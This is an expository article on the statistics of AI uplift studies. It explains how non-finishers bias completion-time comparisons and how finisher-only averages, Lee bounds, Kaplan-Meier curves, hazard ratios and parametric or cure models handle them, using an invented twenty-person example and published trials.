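# Measuring AI uplift when many participants never finish the task

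## What uplift studies time, and who does not finish

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people achieve, or how fast they achieve it. Most are designed like clinical trials. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI, then compare the two groups, called arms. Because chance decides who gets the AI, the arms should on average differ in nothing else, and a gap too large for luck to explain is the effect of the AI. This effect, the uplift, can be zero or negative, which is why Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. They interviewed 16 researchers experienced in such work and discussed 16 studies with them, six on biology and the rest on software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants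 and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

"Uplift" has other uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, notes that the research organisation RAND has used the word for any increase in human performance from AI access, and OpenAI has used it for the gain from one version of a model to the next. What follows covers only the effect on people.

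*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) is a plain example of the design. The researchers recruited 1,001 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to do short tasks alone or with AI. People in the AI arm used a chat window on the task page and had to send at least one message before they could move on. People in the other arm could not use AI, and the page disabled copying and pasting. A hidden timer recorded how long each task took.

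Other studies randomise tasks instead of people. METR (2026), a non-profit institute that tests AI systems, asked 57 experienced open-source programmers to list the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The programmers recorded their hours. An earlier round, in the first half of 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

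### Why researchers use a clock

Completion time is a useful outcome to measure. A computer can record it cheaply and without the participant noticing. Researchers can compare hours worked in a laboratory with hours worked in a law office, but they can't compare 14 points on one marking scheme with 14 points on another. Employers can convert hours into wages, so they can roughly estimate the cost of a job taking 19% longer. Time also distinguishes someone who passes in one hour from someone who passes in seven, even though both get the same pass result. That extra detail is useful in a study with about a hundred participants.

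Completion time is only informative if everyone works to the same standard. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a trial with four workplace tasks and scored both time and quality. Participants with AI earned 25% more points on average and 61% more points per minute, but the two arms did not differ significantly in the time they took. An analysis of time alone would have found no significant effect of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns that completion time may be a poor guide to things like the quality of someone's reasoning.

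A strict standard solves that problem, but only people who meet it have a completion time. On hard tasks, they can be a small minority. In the biology laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the main sequence of tasks. Hard tasks are also the ones that matter most for safety. For example, in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, researchers tested whether AI helps people carry out an entire attack and found generally insignificant differences in how many succeeded. An average completion time in such a study would describe only the few who succeeded.

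Benchmarks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also rely on timed human attempts. The best known, which Witkin criticises in *Against the METR graph*, gives each AI model a "time horizon" by comparing what it can do with how long the same software tasks take people. If some of those people never finished a task, someone still had to decide what length to assign it.

### The kinds of non-finisher

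A finisher completes the task to the required standard before observation ends. Everyone else is a non-finisher, and what a researcher knows about a non-finisher's completion time depends on why they did not finish.

The simplest case is the participant who runs out of time. If the limit is eight hours and she is still working when it arrives, we know only that her completion time is longer than eight hours. She may have been two minutes from finishing, or stuck for hours. Because the limit is the same for everyone, the fact that she reached it gives no further information about her.

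A participant who quits the task is harder to interpret. Suppose he gives up after two and a half hours. His completion time, if he has one, is longer than that, but he probably quit because the work was going badly. It is unclear whether he has a completion time at all, because he never finished, and how long he would have taken if someone had made him continue is hypothetical. The arms may also differ in how many people quit. METR's programmers reported that they were less likely to complete a job once it was assigned to the "AI disallowed" group, and one of them completed none of those jobs.

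Some people leave the study altogether, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the task, such as an illness, a new job or a broken internet connection. The researcher knows only that they had not finished when last seen, which in online experiments may be at the consent form. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), an experiment on essay writing, 342 people entered and 44 either submitted no final essay or submitted one that the researchers could not recover. The main analysis kept the 297 who completed both writing tasks. The share who did not complete was larger in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), near the top of the usual range for online survey experiments, which is 15% to somewhat above 30%. Completion rates in the two arms differed by 0.3 percentage points among less educated participants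 and 3.7 points among more educated ones, with no statistically significant difference overall. That is somewhat reassuring, but two arms can lose equal numbers of people and still lose different kinds of people, for instance if those who dislike chatbots leave one and those who find the task tedious leave the other.

Some participants submit work that fails the standard, so the researcher has only the time to a failed submission. What the researcher can infer from it about the completion time depends on the rules. Participants in the laboratory trial could try each task as often as they liked, so the true completion time was later than any failed sample. Where the rules allow only one submission, the attempt is over, and the participant may believe that she succeeded. Counting her as finished would favor whichever arm submits bad work faster, but discarding her can also bias the comparison.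 *The efficiency-gain illusion* dropped 4.74% of the responses from people working alone and 2.32% from people working with AI, apparently for lack of effort. These exclusions would hardly move an average, but the rate was twice as high among people working alone, and on a harder task the same imbalance could matter a good deal.

Finally, some participants never start, so the researcher knows only that their completion time is greater than zero. Some are reluctant, and others are held back by the study's design. In the laboratory trial, participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. Requirements like this also mean that if AI helps more people pass the first task, the people who reach the second are no longer comparable between arms, even though the original assignment was random.

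METR also found that some tasks never entered its experiment. Between 30% and 50% of its programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. These tasks were never assigned or timed, so no analysis of the recorded times can recover them. METR judged that these missing tasks, together with some programmers' refusal to take part at all, probably made the measured benefit of AI too low.

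### Some notation

Statisticians have standard terms for times that are only partly known. The terms are grim because they come from medicine, where the event being timed was usually a death.

Let T be a person's completion time, counted from the start of the task. For someone who would never finish, however long they worked, T is infinite. A single such person makes the average of T infinite too, which is one reason the phrase "average completion time" can mislead.

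The survival curve is the share of people who have not yet finished at each moment t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

"Survival" here means "still unfinished". The curve starts at 1, when nobody has finished, and steps down each time someone finishes. A curve that falls faster means faster work, and if it levels off above zero, some people will never finish.

The hazard at a given moment is the rate at which people who are still working finish. For a very short interval d, it is the probability that someone who hasn't finished by time t finishes before t + d, divided by d. If the hazard stays at 0.1 per hour, then S(t) = e^(−0.1t), and about 45% of people still haven't finished after eight hours. Quitting also has a hazard, which may differ from the hazard of finishing.

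Researchers do not see T for everyone. Let C be the time at which observation of a person would stop for any reason other than finishing. What they record is the smaller of the two,

X = min(T, C)

together with a note of which came first. When C comes first, the completion time is censored: the researcher knows that T is longer than X and does not know by how much. The time limit, written τ (the Greek letter tau), is the end of the period over which the study compares times, such as eight hours. C can be earlier than τ but not later.

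This record doesn't include the reason a participant stopped unless the researcher writes it down separately. Someone who quits in frustration at 4.5 hours gets the same entry as someone whose computer dies at 4.5 hours, X = 4.5 and not finished.

The last term is estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including how to count events such as quitting. "The effect of AI on completion time" is too vague to be an estimand. One estimand is the difference between the arms in the share of all participants who finish within eight hours, with quitters counted as not finishing. Another is the ratio of average completion times if nobody could quit. These two can have different answers in the same group of people, and a larger study would not remove the difference.

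### Twenty people and two answers

The following data are invented. Twenty people attempt the same task with an eight-hour limit, ten without AI and ten with it. Nobody leaves the study, submits work below the standard or refuses to start, so the only people who don't finish are those who quit the task or run out of time.

| | Without AI (10 people) | With AI (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, after (hours) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7 |
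| Quit, after (hours) | 2.5, 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Still working at 8 hours | 4 people | 2 people |

Seven people finished with AI and four without it. The fastest finisher used AI, and so did the three slowest. Using correct arithmetic on these twenty records, one analyst can report that AI users are 22% slower, and another that they are 1.84 times as fast.

After two hours without AI, one person out of ten has finished and nine are still working, so the share unfinished is 90%. Half an hour later, somebody quits. At three hours a second person finishes, which leaves two finished, one gone and seven still working. The share unfinished now depends on how the analyst counts the person who quit, and the table does not show which way is right. If that person is counted as someone who will never finish, the share is 80%. If their finishing time is treated as unknown beyond 2.5 hours, the analyst has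 to estimate the share from the people who remained.

Researchers handle participants who don't finish in four main ways. The first is to time only the finishers, since only they have completion times. The second is to treat every non-finisher as censored, so that someone who stopped at 4.5 hours counts as needing more than 4.5 hours. The third is to treat not finishing as an outcome and compare how many people in each arm had finished, quit or run out of time by a given hour. The fourth is to measure progress instead of completion. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for example, people with a newer AI model needed about 4.4 hours to speed up a piece of software as much as people with an older model had in eight hours.

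## The view that only finishers should be timed

The simplest way to deal with people who never finish is to leave them out of the timing. The researcher averages the finishers' completion times in each arm, compares the two averages, and usually reports the share who finished separately.

One good reason to time only finishers is that people who ask how long a job takes usually mean how long it takes someone who can do it. If one accountant completes a tax return in three hours and another gives up after ten minutes, nobody would average the two and say the return takes 95 minutes. METR likewise uses successful human attempts to set the length of its benchmark tasks.

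People also fail for reasons that have little to do with a task's length, such as misreading an instruction or being unable to install a program. In *About Time*, a guide to timing people as they use software, Rummel (2020) warns that participants in unsupervised online studies get interrupted, take breaks and get bored. Researchers can learn little about a task from the time recorded for someone who left and never returned.

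Finally, an average over finishers uses only recorded completion times. An analyst who leaves out the person who quit after 2.5 hours in the twenty-person example doesn't have to decide what that record means.

These arguments work well when the goal is to describe a single group of people, but timing only finishers causes problems in an uplift study, which compares two groups.

### The Copilot trial

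The best-known speed-up in this field is an average over finishers. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a small web server in JavaScript and could submit it as often as they liked. Completion time was measured from when a participant received the starting files to their first submission that passed all twelve automatic tests.

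| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 45 | 50 |
| Completed the task and survey | 35 (78%) | 35 (70%) |
| Average time among finishers | 71 minutes | 161 minutes |

Among programmers who finished, those with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it (95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%). In the body of the paper, Peng and colleagues qualify this figure with the phrase "conditioning on completing the task", but the abstract omits the condition and reports that the treatment group completed the task 55.8% faster. The figure excludes 25 of the 95 programmers. The difference in completion rates between the groups was not statistically significant.

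These 25 people's failure to finish was probably related to how long the task would take them. The job advertisement offered $160 for finishing within half an hour, $50 for finishing in about two hours and $20 for taking more than two and a half. People who didn't finish would get less, but a programmer with a lot left to do after two hours would lose little money by quitting, so those who expected to be slow had the most reason to quit.

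The Copilot trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a tool built on OpenAI's early Codex model. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled 16 estimates and found that AI raised programmers' productivity by about a third of a standard deviation, though results differed greatly between studies. These studies used different participants, tools and measures, so their smaller results do not show that leaving out non-finishers inflated the Copilot figure.

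### A trial of a design tool

Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) used the same method in a more recent trial, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, and were more open about it. They recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers and gave half of each group access to Figma Make, which turns written requests into working designs. All four researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool. Participants had to make three changes to a social media app: convert it to dark mode, add an item to a menu, and build a comment panel that opens when the user clicks an icon. A moderator stopped the timer after checking that the result matched a reference image.

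The researchers timed only successful completions, which took about 20% less time with the tool, averaged across the three tasks. Product managers gained the most. For designers, the estimated saving over all three tasks was seven and a half minutes in one statistical model and three minutes in another, and only the first was statistically significant.

On the comment panel, the hardest task, the estimated chance of finishing was also 20 percentage points higher with Figma Make, and 38 points higher among product managers. Stewart and colleagues list as their first limitation that the finishers in the two arms may therefore be different kinds of people. They advise reading the time saving alongside the completion rates.

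That advice is sensible, but it leaves the reader without a way to know how far to adjust the 20%. Of the product managers on the comment panel, 56% finished overall. Together with the 38-point gap, this suggests that roughly 37% finished without the tool and 75% with it. If the tool never prevented anyone from finishing, about half of those who finished with it would have failed without it. These extra finishers were probably less skilled and may have been slow, in which case the recorded saving of 15 minutes underestimates how much time the tool saved managers who would have finished either way. If the tool instead helped the extra finishers finish quickly, the recorded saving is an overestimate.

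### Why the two groups of finishers differ

Finishing happens after random assignment, and AI can affect who finishes. Once the analyst discards the non-finishers, the remaining groups are no longer the randomly assigned ones.

In the twenty-person example, the four fastest people with AI each finished an hour sooner than their counterparts without it, and three more people finished with AI than without. AI users can still look 22% slower when only finishers are timed, because the seven finishers with AI averaged 4.29 hours and the four without it averaged 3.5. The three additional finishers were slow and raised the AI average, while the slow people without AI ran out of time or quit and so were left out of theirs.

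The result also depends on when the study ends. With a limit of five and a half hours instead of eight, the averages would be 2.5 hours with AI and 3.5 without it, so AI users would look 29% faster even though nobody had worked any differently. Similarly, if the AI tool had irritated its three slowest users into giving up, its finishers' average would fall from 4.29 hours to 2.5. Ranking tools by finishers' times can therefore favor a tool that makes slow users quit.

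Medical statisticians call this problem "truncation by death". Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, considers a trial that measures a drug's effect on quality of life when some patients die before the measurement. Those patients have no quality of life to record, just as someone who never finishes a task has no completion time. A drug that keeps very ill patients alive can lower the average among survivors without harming anyone. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor* (2024) calls the comparison of observed survivors "a natural but crude temptation". A larger sample would make the comparison more precise, but the survivors in each arm would still be different populations.

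### Comparing people who would finish either way

A fair comparison of completion times requires people who would finish the task under both conditions. In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed sorting participants by what would happen to them under each treatment, an approach they called principal stratification. In an uplift study, this approach sorts participants into four types.

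| | Would finish with AI | Would not finish with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Would finish without AI** | Always-finisher | Finishes only without AI |
| **Would not finish without AI** | Finishes only with AI | Never finishes |

A person's type is fixed before the study begins, so random assignment spreads each type evenly across the arms. The difference in average time among always-finishers is therefore a real effect of AI:

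E[T(with AI) − T(without AI) | always-finisher]

Researchers see each person under only one condition, so a participant who finishes in six hours with AI may be an always-finisher or someone who could not have finished without AI. As *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains, randomisation shows how many people would finish under each condition but not whether they are the same people. Randomisation therefore cannot determine the effect on always-finishers without further assumptions.

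With one assumption, however, it can give a range. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed the method to study Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Lee wanted to know whether the programme raised hourly wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme also affected who had a job. The assumption, called monotonicity, is that the treatment pushes everyone in the same direction or not at all. In an uplift study, this could mean that AI helps some people finish and never stops anyone from finishing.

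If that is true, nobody finishes only without AI, so everyone who finishes without AI is an always-finisher. The finishers with AI are a mixture of always-finishers and people whom AI enabled to finish. Write F₁ for the share who finish with AI and F₀ for the share who finish without it. The share of AI finishers who owe their success to AI is

p = (F₁ − F₀) / F₁

In the twenty-person example, p is (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.7, or three sevenths, so three of the seven AI finishers needed the AI and the other four are always-finishers. Nobody can tell which four. If they were the fastest four, they took 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, an average of 2.5. If they were the slowest four, they took 4, 6, 7 and 7 hours, an average of 6. The always-finishers without AI averaged 3.5 hours, so AI made always-finishers somewhere between one hour faster and 2.5 hours slower on average.

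These limits, called Lee bounds, are the narrowest that the data and the assumption allow, and here they leave open whether AI speeds people up at all. They also don't account for chance, which would add a great deal of uncertainty with ten people per arm. The claim that AI users were 22% slower was therefore far too confident.

The bounds are much tighter when the two arms finish at similar rates, because there are fewer people to trim. In Lee's data, about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group had jobs after four years, so the method trimmed only 6.8% of the employed programme group. The resulting bounds on the wage effect were about 2% lower and 10% higher. Filling in the missing wages with the highest and lowest plausible values gave a range fourteen times as wide.

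In the Copilot trial, completion rates of 78% with Copilot and 70% without make p equal to 10%. In the worst case for Copilot, those extra 10% were its fastest finishers, so its always-finishers were slower than the reported average. Even if the extra finishers had taken no time at all, the remaining 90% would have averaged 79 minutes, against 161 minutes without Copilot, which is still a reduction of about 51%. Such selection could therefore explain only a small part of the reported 55.8% reduction, provided that Copilot never stopped anyone finishing and leaving aside the wide margin for chance. For product managers building the comment panel, the same reasoning means trimming about half of the AI finishers, and the published averages are not enough to rule out a slowdown.

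### Does AI ever stop someone finishing?

The assumption behind these bounds may well be false. A chatbot can lead a novice to spend the whole session on a wrong approach, or produce code that the user can't repair. In the Figma trial, the tool sometimes failed to display a design, and participants had to prompt it again. Designers with the tool were 7 percentage points less likely to finish the first task and 11 points less likely to finish the second. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are in the opposite direction from the product managers' results, so a tool may hinder skilled users even if it helps unskilled ones.

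Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because nobody can make the same first attempt both with and without AI. Lee describes a partial check for studies in which both arms finish at the same rate. If the assumption holds in such a study, both sets of finishers consist only of always-finishers, so they should have similar backgrounds. If the finishers with AI are much less experienced than the finishers without it, AI has probably helped some people finish and stopped others from finishing. The check can miss a violation of the assumption when these two groups have similar backgrounds.

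Dropping the assumption leaves a wide range of possible effects. In the twenty-person example, 30% of people with AI did not finish, so at most 30% of people could be those who finish only without AI. Since 40% finished without AI, at least 10% must be always-finishers, and possibly only 10%. That would be one person in each group of ten, who could have taken anywhere from 2 to 5 hours in the group without AI and from 1 to 7 hours in the group with it. AI could then have made always-finishers anywhere from four hours faster to five hours slower. This calculation, which Lee credits to Junni Zhang and Rubin, only works when the two completion rates add up to more than 100%. Otherwise, there might be no always-finishers, and the data would not limit the effect at all.

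*Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) relaxes the assumption that the treatment affects everyone's chance of finishing in the same direction. It allows the treatment to help some kinds of people and hinder others, as long as information collected beforehand shows which kind each person is. For the Figma trial, an analyst could assume that the tool only helped product managers finish and only hindered designers on the first two tasks. The analyst would then trim the AI arm among the managers and the other arm among the designers. Semenova found that the original assumption failed even for Job Corps. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) offers bounds that allow for a small share of people affected in the opposite direction from the rest, which is useful when background information is poor but such exceptions are likely to be few.

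### What narrows the bounds

Collecting good information about participants before they start can narrow the range considerably. Suppose everyone in the twenty-person example had taken a short skills test, and each arm contained five strong and five weak participants. Without AI, all four finishers were strong. With AI, four strong participants finished at 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, and three weak ones at 6, 7 and 7. Among strong participants, four out of five finished in each arm, so there is nobody to trim. Among weak participants, nobody finished without AI, so there are no always-finishers. The upper and lower bounds are then equal, and both show that AI made always-finishers one hour faster.

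Real tests predict less accurately but can still help. Semenova shows that, under some simplifying conditions, the width of the bounds is proportional to the variation in outcomes that background information doesn't explain. A researcher planning an uplift study would benefit from giving participants a timed practice task, because their results probably predict completion time better than age or years of experience.

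Some methods produce a single estimate by using background information to calculate each finisher's probability of being an always-finisher, called a principal score, and weighting the times accordingly. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) discusses this approach among several others. The approach works only if the recorded information captures whatever links a person's type to their speed. Motivation, for example, could affect both and is hard to measure.

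Some statisticians object to estimating the effect of AI among always-finishers, the people who would finish with or without it. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that such effects apply to an unknown subset of people, which may be small or even empty, and that it can be unclear how to use them in a decision. An employer can't offer a tool only to always-finishers, because nobody can identify them. In the biology laboratory trial, so few people completed the main sequence of tasks that at most about one participant in twenty could be an always-finisher. The comparison also leaves out everyone who could finish only with AI, since they have no finishing time without it. These people matter most when the worry is that AI lets novices do something dangerous that they could not do alone.

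## The view that an unfinished attempt is a minimum time

Someone who works for eight hours without success has shown that the task takes her more than eight hours. Leaving out slow people like her makes the task look shorter than it is. The alternative is to treat her time as censored, which means counting the eight hours as a minimum and analysing it alongside the finishers' exact times.

*Survival and time-to-event*, an online tutorial, shows how large the errors can be when an analyst drops the unfinished cases. It uses records of 56,253 people in an American health survey, of whom 8,366 had died by the end of follow-up. The tutorial trains a model to predict length of life using only the people who died, then applies it to the 47,887 who were still alive. For 58.5% of them, the predicted date of death had already passed, because the model could not predict a longer life than those it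 was trained on.

METR acknowledges in its paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that the same bias affects its benchmark, because relying on successful attempts makes the task lengths too short.

### Building the curve

*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) introduced the standard way to combine exact times with minimum times. Kaplan and Meier had worked on the problem separately, and according to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, they merged their manuscripts on the advice of the journal's editor.

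Their method splits a long wait into short steps. A person still working after five hours must have gotten through the first hour without finishing, then the second, and so on. The analyst estimates the chance of getting through each step from the people still under observation at that point, then multiplies the chances together. Someone who quit after 2.5 hours counts in the steps before 2.5 hours and drops out of the later ones.

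In the twenty-person example, the arm without AI has four steps, one for each completion.

| Hour | Still working just before | Finish | Share who remain unfinished | Estimated share unfinished so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.7875 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.54 |

In general, if d people finish at a given moment and n were working just before it, the estimate is the product of the fractions for all completions up to time t:

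S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

Nobody without AI finishes after five hours, so their curve stays at 0.54 until the limit. The curve with AI falls to 0.6 after four hours, 0.48 at six and 0.24 at seven. The method therefore estimates that 46% of people would finish within eight hours without AI and 76% with it, although only 40% and 70% did.

The extra six points in each arm come from the people who quit. When someone quits, the method in effect divides that person's weight equally among everybody still working. Without AI, each person starts at 0.1. After the first one quits, the eight who remain have 0.1125 each, and after the second one quits, the five who remain have 0.135 each. Four of those five never finish, and their combined weight is 0.54.

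With so few people, these estimates are very imprecise. Under the usual formula, the standard error is about 0.17 for the estimate of 0.54 and about 0.15 for the estimate of 0.24.

Researchers often summarise a curve by its median, the time by which half the people have finished. The AI curve first drops below one half at six hours, so the median with AI is six hours. The curve without AI never drops below 0.54, so researchers can report only that its median is longer than eight hours. This limits the median's usefulness on hard tasks, where fewer than half the participants may finish in either arm. But reporting a median of more than eight hours is more honest than reporting the finishers' average of 3.5 hours, which doesn't reflect that most people without AI failed.

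### The log-rank test and the hazard ratio

Researchers comparing two whole curves usually begin with the log-rank test. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (Peto, Pike and colleagues, 1977) explained the test for doctors with no statistical training. Each time somebody finishes, the analyst counts how many people in each arm were still working. If AI makes no difference, and five of the nine people still working have AI, the AI arm should get five ninths of that completion on average. Adding up these fractions gives the expected number of completions in each arm.

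In the twenty-person example, eleven people finished the task, seven with AI and four without. If AI had no effect, the expected number would be about 5.5 in each arm, and a difference this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The test therefore gives no clear evidence of uplift.

The same totals give an estimate of the hazard ratio, the rate at which people with AI finish divided by the rate at which people without AI finish:

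hazard ratio = (7 / 5.50) / (4 / 5.50) ≈ 1.75

A researcher could also estimate the hazard ratio with Cox regression, a common statistical model that can adjust for participants' backgrounds. A hazard ratio of 1.75 means that, at any given moment, people still working with AI are 1.75 times as likely to finish in the next few minutes as people still working without it.

A hazard ratio of 1.75 means that AI users take 1/1.75 of the time only if the hazards are constant. If the hazard of finishing rises in proportion to the time already spent, the same ratio means that AI users work only about 1.32 times as fast (the square root of 1.75).

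A single hazard ratio also assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout the task, which it clearly doesn't in the twenty-person example. Over the first five and a half hours, participants in the two arms finished at almost the same rate, with a ratio of 1.03. All three later completions were in the AI arm. The overall ratio of 1.75 is an average of these two periods, and a study with a limit of five and a half hours would have found almost no difference between the arms.

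The two curves cross. The AI arm is ahead for the first five hours, behind between hours five and six, and then ahead again. While it is behind, its share unfinished is 0.60, against 0.54 without AI, even though four people had finished in each arm by the fifth hour. The arm without AI appears to lead only because two of its members had quit, and the method treats them as people who might have finished.

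The log-rank test is weaker when survival curves cross, because early and late differences cancel out. Langthaler, Ma and Beck (2026), in *Detecting Early and Late Divergences in Survival Curves Using Nonparametric Effect Measures*, describe a trial of radiotherapy for patients whose melanoma had spread to the brain. Median survival was 16.5 months with radiotherapy and 13 months without, yet the log-rank test gave practically no evidence of a difference (P = 0.89). The treated patients did slightly better at first and slightly worse later.

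Uplift studies could easily produce this pattern. An AI tool might slow people down while they learn to use it and then speed them up, or it might help with the easy first part of a task and mislead them on the rest. Cancer drugs that act through the immune system often have delayed effects, and *Statistical Considerations for Evaluating Treatment Effect under Various Non-proportional Hazard Scenarios* (2024) notes that these make the hazard ratio hard to interpret.

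As one alternative, Langthaler and colleagues use the chance that a randomly chosen person from one arm finishes before a randomly chosen person from the other. In the twenty-person example, the person with AI finishes first about 61% of the time, if pairs in which neither person finishes within the limit count as ties. This number is easy to explain and doesn't require a constant hazard ratio, though it can still hide a change in the effect's direction over time.

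Comparing hazards has another problem that no choice of test removes. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable at the start, but the hazard ratio at six hours compares only the people still working then. If AI has already helped the moderately skilled to finish, the people left in the AI arm are less skilled than those left in the other arm. The hazard ratio can then shrink over time even if AI helps each person as much as before. Comparing the curves avoids this problem because each curve describes everyone who started.

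### Going beyond the time limit

The Kaplan-Meier curve stops at eight hours, so it cannot give an average completion time if some participants are still working then. To estimate the average, a researcher needs a parametric model, which is a formula for the whole curve with a few numbers estimated from the data.

The simplest is the exponential model, in which the hazard is a constant, λ. Someone who finishes at time t contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model. Someone who is still unfinished at time t contributes only e^(−λt). With d completions and W hours of work in total, the likelihood is

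λ^d × e^(−λW)

This is largest when λ = d/W, so the estimated mean time is W/d, the total working time divided by the number of completions. Participants who don't finish add to W but not to d.

Without AI, the ten people worked for 53 hours and completed the task four times, or 13.25 hours per completion. With AI, they worked for 50.5 hours and completed it seven times, or 7.21 hours per completion. By this measure, AI users are 1.84 times as fast, whereas they looked 22% slower in the same records when only finishers were counted. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about half as fast to about six times as fast.

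Chance is only part of the problem. The model estimates that the task takes over thirteen hours on average without AI, but nobody in the study worked for more than eight. This assumes that the four people still working at the time limit would have finished at the same rate as people did earlier, however long they continued.

A constant hazard is a plausible assumption for human work. *Beyond Average* (Rummel, 2017) studied an online task with 69 participants and found that, after the first person finished, the rest finished at a steady rate, much like radioactive decay. The model needs an initial delay because nobody can finish before clicking through the steps.

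Two other models allow the hazard to change. The Weibull model has the curve

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k the shape. If k is 1, this is the exponential model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises the longer people work, and if k is below 1, it falls. In the log-normal model, the logarithms of the completion times follow a bell curve. Its hazard rises at first and eventually falls, so a few people take an extremely long time.

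There is evidence for both Weibull and log-normal distributions. Rummel fitted Weibull models with an initial delay to 144 tasks from tests of business software and got an acceptable fit for 98.6% of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that human times on its tasks were roughly log-normal. But tests like Rummel's seldom have more than 15 participants, and with so few people, several models can fit equally well.

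The choice matters a good deal in the twenty-person example. Fitting all three models to the same records gives these results:

| Model | Mean without AI (hours) | Mean with AI (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 13.25 | 7.21 | 1.84 |
| Log-normal | 11.4 | 7.2 | 1.58 |
| Weibull | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.53 |

The models' estimates differ mostly for the period after the study ends. For people without AI, the estimated share still unfinished at eight hours is between 49% and 55%, close to the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 54%. At twenty hours, it is 6% under the Weibull model, 14% under the log-normal and 22% under the exponential. The study's data cannot show which of these later estimates is right.

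The Weibull shape k is also limited evidence of how individuals' pace changes as they work. Rummel suggests that a k below 1 shows something slowing people down as they work, while a k above 1 may reflect learning. But a falling hazard (k below 1) can also come from mixing fast and slow people. If everyone has a constant hazard, but some people's is high and others' is low, the fast ones finish early and the slow ones remain, so the group's hazard falls although nobody has slowed down.

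*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a version of this for AI agents. It examines whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a task, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed, or declines. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard, with the level varying from task to task. A single Weibull curve fitted to all the tasks had a shape of 0.53, which looks like a steep decline. The same reasoning applies to people, so a shape below 1 in an uplift study is not evidence that participants got tired or stuck.

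### People who would never finish

All three models assume that everybody would finish eventually. For someone who lacks the necessary skill, that is false. Cure models drop this assumption. They take their name from cancer research, where some patients are cured and never relapse. If π is the share of people who would never finish, and S₀(t) is the survival curve for everyone else, then

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(t)

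An uplift study can use this to separate AI's effect on how many people can do the task from its effect on how fast those people do it. If some participants would never finish (π > 0), the mean time over everyone is infinite, and a figure such as "1.84 times as fast" no longer describes the whole arm.

π is hard to estimate. Without AI, the curve is flat from five hours to eight, but this is weak evidence that 54% of people would never finish, because only four people were still working during those three hours. If each had the constant hazard of one completion per 13.25 hours, there would be a 40% chance that none of them finished in that time. Peto and colleagues warn against reading a flat stretch at the end of a curve as an absence of risk unless many patients remain under observation well into it. Kaplan and Meier are stricter. If half of a sample dies on the first day and the other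 half is alive after 1,000 days, they would report 50% survival at 1,000 days and make no claim about how many survive forever.

A cure model is therefore most useful when the time limit is long and completions have clearly stopped well before it. With a short limit, researchers can't distinguish a participant who would never finish from one who needs another day.

### What quitting does to the estimate

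A person who quit after 4.5 hours clearly needed more than 4.5 hours to finish. The estimates above depend on a much stronger assumption, called independent censoring, that people who stop being observed would have finished at the same rate as those still working.

The time limit does not violate this assumption, because it removes nobody from the comparison before eight hours. If nobody quits, the Kaplan-Meier curve is the share of people who haven't finished at each point in time, and the limit matters only for estimates beyond eight hours. An engineering example from NIST, the American standards institute, has the same structure. The test ended at its scheduled 500 hours regardless of the units' condition, with ten still running.

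Quitting is different, because people decide to quit partly because of how the task is going. Rummel treated every failure as related to the task, considering failures for unrelated reasons, such as broken equipment, very rare in software tests.

In the twenty-person example, the Kaplan-Meier method gives the person who quit at 2.5 hours without AI a 40% chance of finishing by eight hours if they had continued. It gives the person who quit at 4.5 hours without AI a 20% chance. The person who quit at 4.5 hours with AI gets a 60% chance, because three of the five AI users who continued past that point finished. If people quit because they were stuck, all three figures are too high, and the curves make the task look easier than it was.

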